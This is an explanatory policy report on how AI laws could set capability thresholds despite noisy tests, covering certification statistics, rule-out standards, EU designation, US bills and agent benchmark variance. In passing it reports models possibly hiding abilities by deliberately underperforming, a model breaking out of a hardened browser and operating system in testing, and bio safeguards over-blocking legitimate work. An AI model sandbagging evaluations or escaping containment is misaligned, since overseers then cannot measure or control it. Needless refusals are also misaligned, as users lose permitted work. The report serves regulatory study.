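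The safety tests are also less mature than the capability tests. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity testing fairly well developed but places tests for manipulation and loss of control at an early stage, although the first tier would rely on quick checks for those two risks. Many existing safety tests cover only narrow topics, and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Vanschoren also thinks that a simple score cannot establish a complete risk profile, and wants human experts to probe models for weaknesses that fixed tests miss. Such probing is hard to standardise across testers. The dual trigger only partly fits the idea of an official test, and the expert probing would probably have to inform a later judgement.

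### Certifying a failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose making the margin of error part of the legal test. They discuss the reliability of high-risk AI systems such as automatic brakes, but their method could in principle apply to capabilities.

An authority first publishes an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs to which it applies. Levy and Perl regard this as a value judgement, like setting a speed limit, that engineers should not make alone. A tester then draws inputs from that range and calculates an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than δ. A developer can work out in advance how many trials it needs, and anyone who repeats the test uses the same δ and input range.

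In a capability trigger, "failure" would mean that the model succeeded at a task the legislature was worried about. A certificate would show with, say, 99% confidence that the model's success rate was below the threshold. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools that Levy and Perl use, limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Under this inequality, a margin of two percentage points requires about 5,800 independent tasks. With only 50 tasks, the margin is 21 points, so a model would have to score below about 29% to be certified as having a true rate under 50%.

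Very low failure rates are much harder to certify. Levy and Perl's braking example borrows aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Confirming a rate that low with 99% confidence would require about 2 × 10^18 trials if Hoeffding's inequality were applied directly. Even if the system never failed in testing, a simpler calculation would require 4.6 billion trials. Their main method needs far fewer because it assumes that the system's confidence in its best wrong answer follows a normal distribution when the input varies slightly. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this assumption is often false for language models when the variation consists of typing errors, and that the formal guarantee then fails. They add that industry has not yet adopted these tools.

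Defining the range of inputs may be the bigger problem for capability tests. Nobody has defined the population of science questions or hacking tasks that a test should draw from. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about their programming problems, which were the most recent ones available. The ±0.25 margin on GPT-4o's score also depends on such an undefined population, so it is an estimate and not a guarantee.

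Testing can also end without an answer. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) studies audits that check whether an AI system treats groups equally, within a legal tolerance. The auditor collects observations one at a time and, after each, certifies compliance, finds a violation or continues. For systems close to the tolerance, more detailed data did not always make the audit faster or more conclusive. An official capability test designed this way would need a limit on the number of trials and a rule for models whose status is still undecided at that limit.

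## The view that a model counts as over the line until tests rule it out

Supporters of a precautionary approach would treat a model as covered when an official test is inconclusive, just as if it had scored high. Under this "rule-out" standard, if there was good reason to think that a model might have a dangerous ability, its developer would take on the extra duties until it had shown that the model fell short of the threshold.

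The main argument for the standard is that completing a task shows a model can do it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because the testers may have used a poor prompt or scaffold. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but cannot set an upper one. Its best example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in a cybersecurity benchmark. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when given several.

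When testers find no dangerous ability in a model, how much that should reassure a regulator depends on how good the testers are. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If the testers would find an existing ability 80% of the time, their failure to find it lowers the chance to about 8%. If they would find it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 23%. In practice nobody knows the testers' success rate because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, there is no principled way to tell whether testers have got the most out of a model.

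The problem is easier when the worry is that people will misuse the model. Testers then only have to be better than the likely attackers, and the developer can help them by providing a version without safety training or letting them train the model further for the dangerous task. Testers lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (its parameters). If the worry is that the model itself will act harmfully, testers have to find everything it could do on its own, including abilities it might hide by deliberately performing badly. Barnett and Thiergart don't think anyone can currently justify claiming to have done this.

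### Making developers justify their tests

Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) turns this argument into a proposal for regulation. A developer that relied on test results would have to publish the assumptions behind them and justify each one, and outside experts would review the case. It could withhold details that might help attackers. For an existing model, the main assumptions are:

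- The testers have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real, dangerous ones.
- The testers have brought out the model's full abilities.

Testers use substitute tasks because they can't ask a model to carry out a real attack. A model's failure at a substitute is reassuring only if nobody could succeed at the real task without the skill the substitute tests. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough for someone to notice.

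If the reviewers found the justification inadequate, development would have to stop, just as it would if the tests had revealed unacceptable danger. Barnett and Thiergart also say that developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well, so a strict version of their rule could immediately halt work on the most advanced models. That is much harsher than the duties in the EU's AI Act. A legislature could keep the duty to justify but attach a milder consequence to failure, such as placing the model in the regulated class. Developers would then know what to submit, though they would still have to guess what the reviewers would accept.

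### Using the upper end of the interval

A statistical version of the standard would be easier to write into a statute. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) discuss tests of "uplift", which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. They suggest that a developer could check that either the average uplift or, as a precaution, the upper end of its confidence interval is below the threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they want more testing with a larger sample.

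Suppose the threshold is an uplift of 20 percentage points, and a trial finds 12 points with a margin of ±11. The model would pass under a rule based on the average but fail under one based on the upper end of the range, which is 23. With four times as many participants, the margin would be about ±5.5. If the average stayed at 12, the upper end would fall to 17.5 and the model would pass under both rules. The developer can therefore remove the doubt by paying for better evidence, as supporters of the precautionary view intend. A rule based on the average gives a developer with a favourable result no reason to continue testing.

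But the confidence interval covers only chance variation. If GPT-4 Turbo had exploited 5 flaws out of 100, the upper end of a 95% interval would have been about 11%, far below the 71% it reached with a better scaffold. Raman and colleagues therefore also want a margin of safety in the threshold itself. For models whose weights the developer will publish, they suggest a threshold as low as halfway to the level of a human expert, because anyone can go on improving such a model and the developer can't take it back. They don't derive the halfway point from data.

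Both margins still leave a borderline, but they move it down to the bottom of a guard band (a safety margin below the threshold), where wrongly exempting a model is less dangerous.

### What companies did when they were unsure

Anthropic applied a rule-out standard to itself in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out. The model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some of the substitute tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from any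 model they had tested before.

The company added software that blocks harmful biological information and tightened its security against theft of the weights. It described these measures as provisional and said it might switch them off if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It also judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, did not come near the threshold, so the standard did distinguish between the two new models.

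OpenAI took a similar approach that year. Its safety advisory group had found that o3 and o4-mini did not reach the "High" level in biology and chemistry, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent, which can use tools and outside data, had this ability, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. It gave the same reason for applying them to gpt-5-thinking.

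In 2026, OpenAI was briefly unsure whether its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, one step above High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule this out, based on a few days of preliminary tests and the opinions of experts. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began to monitor the model wherever it acted as an agent, including during training.

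By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. A perfect score on the public benchmark ExploitBench was inconclusive, because the model might have seen the flaws in its training data. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. In expert-led trials it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later, with stronger protections.

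Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, also dated 1 September, shows that a company can treat doubt about one ability differently from doubt about another. Anthropic's first weapons threshold, CB-1, is close to the one that applied to Opus 4 but covers only chemical and biological weapons. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions on which experts average 0.22. On a test of designing DNA that evades safety screening, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic doubts that the test's grading reflects real-world success. The company concluded that the model "may" cross the threshold and applied the safeguards.

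The second threshold, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapon and depends on whether the model can replace a world-leading specialist. No expert rated the model at that level, and testers found that it had few original ideas and made errors that only an expert would catch. Yet in a planning exercise about a crop disease, graders could not reliably tell the work of general microbiologists using the model from that of specialists using it. Anthropic decided, "with some uncertainty", that the model was below CB-2, but added extra biology safeguards anyway. Under a strict rule-out standard, the model would probably have counted as above CB-2. In tests of online influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range associated with the company's manipulation threshold. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the people being influenced were simulated and the test seemed too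 easy to distinguish between strong models.

### Whether anyone can prove a negative

Critics can say that developers cannot meet a rule-out standard if tests never give an upper bound. More than a year after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and it continued to treat its leading models as if they did. Astra's case ended quickly because the answer was yes, and a single convincing demonstration can establish that.

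Certainty is too high a standard for any law, though, and companies already rule abilities out, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4 and OpenAI did for o3. A workable statute would have to define how much effort is enough. It could, for example, count an ability as ruled out if a qualified outside team, given a version without safety training and permission to train it further, failed to reach the threshold within a set number of weeks. Developers could plan for that test. It would suit misuse better than autonomous action, for which Barnett and Thiergart's objection remains unanswered. Even for misuse, Anthropic reports that its version without safeguards occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks.

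### A presumption that may cover every model

The doubt also tends to extend to more models over time. As models improve, fewer fall clearly below a fixed threshold, and older tests become too easy to show that a model is below it. Taken literally, the argument that tests give only a lower bound on capability applies even to weak models, since somebody might always find a better scaffold.

One reply is that a law could let a developer clear a model by comparing it with a stronger one, without repeating every test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on the finding that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. But the comparison helps only if the stronger model was cleared, and a model that is weaker overall may still be stronger in biology. A compute filter could exempt the smallest models from this process.

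If nearly all leading models have the ability, covering them all is correct, and their developers know that the duties apply to them. The presumption does more harm if they don't. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the safeguards had stopped too much legitimate work. Fable 5 continued to block requests in areas such as virology and toxicology. A company can therefore make its precautions less restrictive without abandoning them. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still described strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on the general version.

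### Voluntary caution and legal duties

The companies' decisions are weaker support for a law than they appear, because a company that acts voluntarily chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and can change both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accuses the company of changing an earlier promise, and a commenter there asks how Anthropic distinguishes a model that has reached ASL-3 from one that the company treats as if it had.

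That distinction could be useful in law, because a statute could let developers accept the duties without admitting that the model is dangerous. When fines are at stake, a developer that writes "we cannot rule this out" may create evidence against itself, and its lawyers will advise it not to write that. Voluntary and legal commitments are already less distinct than they were, because Anthropic now also uses its weapons thresholds in its framework for complying with California's law and the EU's code of practice.

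Developers would still have a reason to interpret doubtful results in their own favour. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about this and related problems. They generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. The statement with the most support, at 1.56 on a scale from −2 to 2, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds.

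A rule-out standard partly corrects this incentive, because a developer that runs poor tests remains subject to the duties. This works only if something other than the developer's own suspicion triggers the presumption that a model is over the line. Training compute could be the trigger, as it is for the AI Act's presumption, which developers can contest.

### Limiting the presumption in time

A legislature could also make the presumption expire, say after 90 days, unless the authority renewed it with reasons. That would have been long enough for Astra, whose status OpenAI settled in 25 days. Opus 4 would have been a harder case because the tests had neither shown the ability nor ruled it out, so an automatic expiry would have ended the duties while the model's status was still uncertain.

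It would be safer to let the presumption expire only after the model had been tested to an agreed standard. The developer would then know the date and the work required, and the authority could not prolong the duties by leaving the case open. The authority would need the power to reopen a case if someone found a much better scaffold, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo. For a model with published weights, reopening the case would come too late to restrict access, so the developer should have to finish the testing before release.

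## The view that an authority should decide case by case

If a presumption ends only after good enough testing, somebody has to judge when the testing is good enough. Supporters of the fourth view would have an authority decide a model's status, and no single score would settle it. The authority would weigh all the test results together with other facts, such as how the developer built the model, how many people use it and what has gone wrong so far. It would give reasons for its decision, and the developer could challenge them.

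Several weak pieces of evidence can together be stronger than any one of them. Suppose three tests each have a one-in-four chance of putting a model on the wrong side of a threshold, and the authority initially considers both sides equally likely. If the errors are independent and all three tests agree, the chance they are wrong is about 4%. But errors are rarely independent. If all three testers use a scaffold that works badly with the model, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

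An official can also recognise a result that makes no sense. DeepSeek's R1, for example, got a very low score because it ran out of tokens, and an authority with discretion could have ordered a new test. Judgement is less useful for a model at 49% or 51%, where the score contains no obvious mistake and the other evidence may be as evenly balanced.

### Notification, argument and designation in the EU

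Article 52 of the AI Act already contains a procedure of this kind. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The start of the two weeks is fairly easy to establish if the developer relies on training compute, but harder if it relies on capability tests, because a model can meet the condition before any test shows it. If the threshold is 50% and an unchanged model scores 49% in March and 51% in April, the developer can't tell when the two weeks began. If the developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can formally decide that the model belongs to the regulated class ("designate" it) once it learns of the model.

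When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Pointing out that the tests are noisy probably won't be enough, since the developer has to show that there is no systemic risk and a wide margin of error leaves the risk in doubt. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end; otherwise the model stays in the class. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the developer must comply with the duties while it waits.

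If no developer has notified a model, the Commission can designate it on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The panel must give reasons for an alert, but the Commission doesn't have to follow it. The Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which have no weights, so it could rely on high benchmark scores and give little importance to a small number of users, or the reverse. The Act doesn't state how sure the Commission must be. Under Article 94, developers have the same procedural rights as other firms under EU product law, including a statement of reasons and normally at least ten working days to comment before a decision.

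Measurement error therefore affects developers differently on each side of the compute threshold. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 operations must itself remove the doubt about its model, but if it used 9 × 10^24, the Commission must make the case for designation.

Six months after a designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reassess the model. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, and the Commission may decline to reopen the case. A lower score on a second run of the same test would probably not qualify, but evidence that the model had seen the answers during training might. Progress in other models can also be a reason, because the Act compares models with the most advanced ones, and a designated model may be well behind them after six months. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six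 months to ask again. Article 52 gives this right only to developers of designated models and does not mention those whose models entered the class through notification.

A developer also normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The duties continue in the meantime unless the court suspends them. A judgment often takes more than a year, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. EU judges usually leave the Commission some latitude on technical questions.

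The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Secondary reports in May 2026 described some designations, but the reports remain unconfirmed and do not show how the Commission would weigh a benchmark score.

### American proposals to block models

The American proposals of 2026 would allow the government to block a model altogether, so a wrong decision could harm a developer much more than it would in the EU. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models.

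Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In practice, any doubt about the test results would count against the developer, because it could not release the model until the regulator was satisfied.

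Under the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and describes an emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues report that this power would begin almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. The Secretary could therefore have the power to halt models more than a year before developers had the standards that would help them predict such orders.

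Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first of the FRONTIER Act's two versions on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards but keeps a power to block models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) sets out in detail how a case-by-case decision could work. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model trained with more than 10^26 operations after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. "Imminent" means only "present or impending". Because those words describe the risk and not the harm, a model that could help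 someone build a weapon over several years might qualify today. The bill contains no test score or minimum probability.

The decision would have up to four stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on the basis of a preliminary determination. The developer normally first gets notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days.
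2. The developer has ten days to request an expedited hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, give the developer all the information behind the order, and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. The Secretary may issue a final order, with a written statement of the facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding.
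4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court can set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

The bill does not define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that something has happened. If that meaning applied here, a test result with a wide margin of error might be enough. The court would then ask whether the Secretary had reasoned sensibly from the evidence, which would be easier for the government to show than that the model was dangerous.

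Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary chooses the hearing officer, and judges can't review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of business over a misread test and have no ordinary way to bring the mistake before a judge. The bill limits the damage by barring a second provisional order on the same facts.

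In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Under the bill, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer could contest the evidence before losing the right to release the model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

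| Procedure | Finding that matters | Who makes it | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU designation | Capabilities or impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities | European Commission | The Commission has to make the case for the extra duties |
| MONITOR Act | Approval for release | Regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer has to wait |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | Secretary of Commerce | The standards would have to settle this |
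| FRONTIER Act, July version | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary can act on "adequate evidence" |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | The developer can release the model |

Hashim and colleagues compare the powers in the three proposals in Congress but not the standards of proof or the routes of appeal, which could matter just as much to a developer with a borderline model. If the evidence suggested a 40% chance that a model had a dangerous ability, a regulator that had to be satisfied the model was safe would refuse approval, but a court applying the ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not", would allow the release.

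### Limits on the growth of capabilities

Two of the newest proposals would let officials regulate how quickly models improve. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could require companies to set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development.

California legislators introduced a package of AI bills on 7 December. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes one of them as a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A separate bill introduced that day, SB 27, comes closest to a legal limit on measured capability. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that SB 27 would cap the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research and delay the use of new models for such research. It could also lead to limits on how fast, or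 even how far, capabilities advance, and the government would decide how to change those limits over time.

A growth limit would be harder to plan for than a fixed threshold. The developer would have to forecast its next model's ability and guess where officials would have set the limit by the time training finished. Measured growth is also the difference between two scores, each with its own error. Because none of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws, federal and California officials could reach different conclusions about the same model.

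### Moving the uncertainty to the official

Critics of discretion can argue that it only moves the uncertainty from the test score to the official. A developer can estimate how often a test run will put its model on the wrong side of a fixed threshold, but it can't make a similar estimate for the decisions of a Secretary of Commerce, who may leave office after an election or come under pressure from the industry. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to consult the department's under secretary for AI security, but doesn't require the under secretary's agreement.

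Even supporters of strong regulation share some of this concern. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. Mowshowitz now accepts that risk because AI that improves itself may be less than a year away. That is a reason to act quickly, but it gives developers no more reason to expect predictable decisions.

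An authority also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a federal release requirement would be effective only if CAISI could keep pace with every frontier release. Under an approval system, a shortage of testers would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. Where the government has to act before duties apply, as in an EU designation, the shortage might leave dangerous models unexamined.

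Defenders of case-by-case decisions can reply that a fixed test also depends on discretion, exercised earlier and less visibly. For example, someone has to choose the reference model, and that choice greatly changes how many models are covered. A developer just above the threshold gets no individual explanation of it. When an official must give reasons for each decision, others can at least criticise the judgement, and later developers can learn from the published decisions.

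The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, at this scale, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones. Having so few labs also makes it easier to decide case by case, because one office could know them all well and treat them consistently. But five labs will produce few decisions, and a decision about one generation of models may offer little guidance for the next.

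In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues that AI is too hard to measure and changes too quickly for fixed rules to work. He would rely on competing private verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Developers would then have to predict the verifiers' judgement as well as the government's, and licensing would have to keep the verifiers' standards similar.

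Discretion is more predictable when officials commit themselves in advance. The July version of the FRONTIER Act binds the Secretary fairly well once an order exists, because the order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it when the developer meets them. The bill binds the Secretary less before that. Before making a final order, the Secretary must apply any relevant test methods the department has published, but the bill doesn't require the department to publish any. A legislature could require publication and make the official explain any decision that departed from the test result. Developers could then predict most decisions from their own scores, and the authority could still correct a result as implausible as R1's.

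## How much agent scores change from run to run

A developer can predict an authority's decision from its own score only if another run of the test would give nearly the same score. The four views first disagree about whether the noise is small enough for that. If it is, an official test can classify almost every model reliably; otherwise, there is a stronger case for counting compute or letting an authority weigh other evidence.

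### Why agents vary

A model often reaches the same answer to a multiple-choice question even when its reasoning is worded differently. Early choices matter more in agent tasks, because an agent may take dozens of steps and the text of each step becomes part of the input for the next.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same coding task that produced identical text for 93 tokens. One run then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent searched a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task.

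Both runs used a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks the most probable next token, so in theory they should have been identical. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why such runs often differ. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of this batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny difference can change which one the model picks, so an agent's path can depend on how busy the server was.

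Engineers can largely remove the variation caused by rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that more precise, 32-bit arithmetic mostly solves the problem, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition a "tractable engineering problem", though it slows the model down. A regulator could require exact repetition for an official test. But the test would then repeat only one of the many sequences of actions the model might take, and users who run the model at its normal temperature would still get the others.

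### Sixty thousand attempts at one test

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 coding tasks. They paired each of three models with each of two scaffolds, then ran the full test ten times per pair at its usual temperature and ten times at zero, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

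| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

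The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. This gap grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is the better guide for a legislature. The median standard deviation was about 1.5 points, the same as for the 51% model in the opening example.

The standard deviation was never lower at temperature zero, and in four of the six pairs it was higher. Ten runs give a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so the increase could be due to chance. The drop in DeepSWE-preview's average score is much clearer, at 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other. A protocol that set the temperature to zero for consistency would have made this model look much weaker than it is in normal use, without making its score steadier.

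The noise comes entirely from tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. If pᵢ is the chance of solving task i, N is the number of tasks and the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of one run is

σ = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

An agent's score changes from run to run only because of tasks that it solves on some attempts and fails on others. In five attempts, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results varied on about 37% of tasks. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the figure was 27%.

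### Newer models and other tests

The three models in that study are open-weight and well behind today's leading models. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which operated a desktop computer in 50 tasks. Over five runs it averaged 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. It got full marks on 42 tasks in every run and never got full marks on six, so only two tasks varied. The standard deviation is what one would expect if Astra failed both of those tasks in the same run and so scored four points lower than in the others. Astra was therefore very consistent, but on such a short test each failure lowers the score by two points.

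More capable models aren't always more consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested 15 models on two agent benchmarks and found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model produced mixed results on 16 of 32 test items over five runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that, across four tasks, 42% of the combinations of agent setup and task finished in some runs but not others.

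How much a total score varies between runs also depends on the test. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three full repetitions gave standard deviations of 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) repeated one setup 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a tool-use test graded by a language model, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 5 points. A legislature should not assume that the 1.5 points from SWE-bench Verified apply to the test it chooses.

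### Computing resources and time limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* shows that computing resources alone moved a score by 6 points in a 2026 experiment. The test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic first treated this amount as a hard limit and stopped any attempt as soon as it needed more. The company then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit.

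As resources rose to three times the recommended amount, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing a large set of standard software. Under tight limits, this used up the memory before they had written any code. Other models did the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory.

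The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.5 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of differences below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. It has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but hasn't measured this. If Anthropic is right, a tester who runs a test 20 times in one afternoon will underestimate how much scores vary.

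Time limits can affect scores even more. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench had run out of time. A longer limit closed a 20-point gap between scaffolds for GPT-5.4 and narrowed the gap for GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied token budgets, which limit how much text a model can read and write during an attempt. They compared each test's usual budget with a much larger one:

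| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, coding | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the study used only 12 problems and the models differed widely. The results on hacking challenges are more worrying for a safety law, because all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models also generally scored higher at large budgets, so a fixed budget may understate models' ability more with each generation. But extra tokens don't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*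 (2026), a joint testing exercise, reports that one model regularly used up its budget on the hacking test Cybench and gained almost nothing when the testers simulated a larger one.

The protocol must also specify how many times an agent may submit an answer. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the test.

### Prompts and graders

Evidence about prompt wording is mixed, and much of it comes from question-answering tests. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed questions without changing their meaning. In the worst case, typing errors and similar changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrases are more relevant, because an official prompt is unlikely to contain typing errors. They lowered Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7,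 with GPT-5 set to reason as little as possible.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a smaller effect. Four versions of the prompt for a general-knowledge test gave scores between 83.9% and 85.3%. For agents, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that some models are much more sensitive to paraphrasing than others. A fixed prompt makes results more repeatable but may favour some developers' models.

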